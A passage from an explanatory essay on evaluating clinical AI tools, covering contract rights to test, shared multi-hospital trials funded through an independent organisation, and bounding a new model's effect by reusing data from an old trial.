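Since April 2025, US federal guidance has required agencies' AI contracts to allow regular monitoring and independent evaluation. But the guidance is not a statute, so a later administration can withdraw it. Ho and colleagues want Congress or the White House budget office to declare that contract clauses banning testing are unenforceable when a system affects people's rights or safety.

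Removing a restriction does not guarantee more openness. Federal rules limited gag clauses in health-record contracts in 2020. The American Medical Association's *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?* (2025) cites a study of whether researchers then published more screenshots of the software. Screenshots appeared in 7.5% of articles on its safety and usability, compared with 7.6% before. The study gives no sign of a large change, but it only compares screenshot rates before and after the rules, so it cannot show whether hospitals became more willing to share problems in other ways.

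A right to evaluate is more useful if the contract also provides the means. A hospital could require the seller to keep one version available throughout a trial, store every risk score, and allow the hospital to hide alerts for a random group of patients. The hospital could also use the stored scores to compare patients just above and below the alert threshold, as researchers did at Stanford.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling reviewers' access rights in advance, so that an AI developer is less able to restrict access once a review is under way. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Both measures would make it easier to check whether safeguards work in tests, but they would not provide the missing record of how much harm occurs without those safeguards.

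### Shared trials

Sharing a trial addresses the incentive problem. If the 500 hospitals in the example split the $300,000 cost, each would pay $600 for information worth $150,000 to it. Even if coordinating so many hospitals raised the cost to $10 million, each would pay only $20,000.

A shared trial also solves the problem of small samples. If an AI alert prevents one death per 1,000 patients, comparing it with a simple score takes about 612,000 patients, or about 1,200 from each of 500 hospitals. Randomising whole wards would require more patients, but still a manageable number. The main difficulty is that every hospital would like to see the result without contributing. Epic could organise such a trial, since its customers use the same record system, but it has the most to lose from a bad result.

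Ho and colleagues therefore suggest an independent organisation supported by a dedicated fund. Their model is MDRC, a non-profit founded in the 1970s to run randomised trials of US social programmes. The US government had a smaller unit of this kind, the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which had completed more than 120 evaluations for federal agencies since 2015. It no longer exists, so a new organisation would need funding that does not depend on one administration.

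Shared trials would have helped most with hospital alerts and with language models in clinics like Penda's. They would have been unnecessary in Wisconsin, which already had enough data. Shared trials can hide differences between sites, so the organisers should plan from the start to compare, for example, hospitals with and without a response team.

### Reusing an old trial for a new model

Researchers can sometimes estimate what a new model would do by running it on patient records from an old trial and checking where its predictions differ from those of the model used in the trial.

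Suppose 1,000 patients in a trial had doctors who used an old diagnostic model. The new model gives the same diagnosis for 900 of them, of whom 855 recovered. If doctors would have treated those 900 the same way with the new model, only the outcomes of the other 100 are uncertain. Anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered, so the overall recovery rate with the new model would be between 85.5% and 95.5%, which is too wide a range to be much use.

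*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* narrows such ranges by assuming that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. Suppose the old model was wrong about all 100 of the uncertain patients, 80 of whom recovered anyway, and the new model was right about all of them. Under this assumption, at least 80 would have recovered with the new model, which raises the lower limit to 93.5%. The new model therefore appears to help if 92% of patients recovered in the group whose doctors had no model, but if 94% did, the old trial cannot show whether it helps.

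If the old trial included two models, researchers can partly check the assumption. They look at patients for whom only one model was right, and see whether those whose doctors used that model did at least as well as those whose doctors used the other. Worse outcomes would count against the assumption, but equal or better outcomes would not prove it. So far the researchers have demonstrated the method only in a simulation.

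The method also requires that predictions do not change the condition they predict. This holds for mammography, because the software's output does not affect whether a woman has a tumour. Swedish researchers could in principle use the method to judge a newer version of Transpara without randomising another 100,000 women. The requirement fails for deterioration alerts, because an alert can lead to prompt treatment that prevents the deterioration. The method is also difficult to apply to language models such as the one in AI Consult, because they write free text, and two pieces of advice that make the same point may still lead a clinician to do different things.
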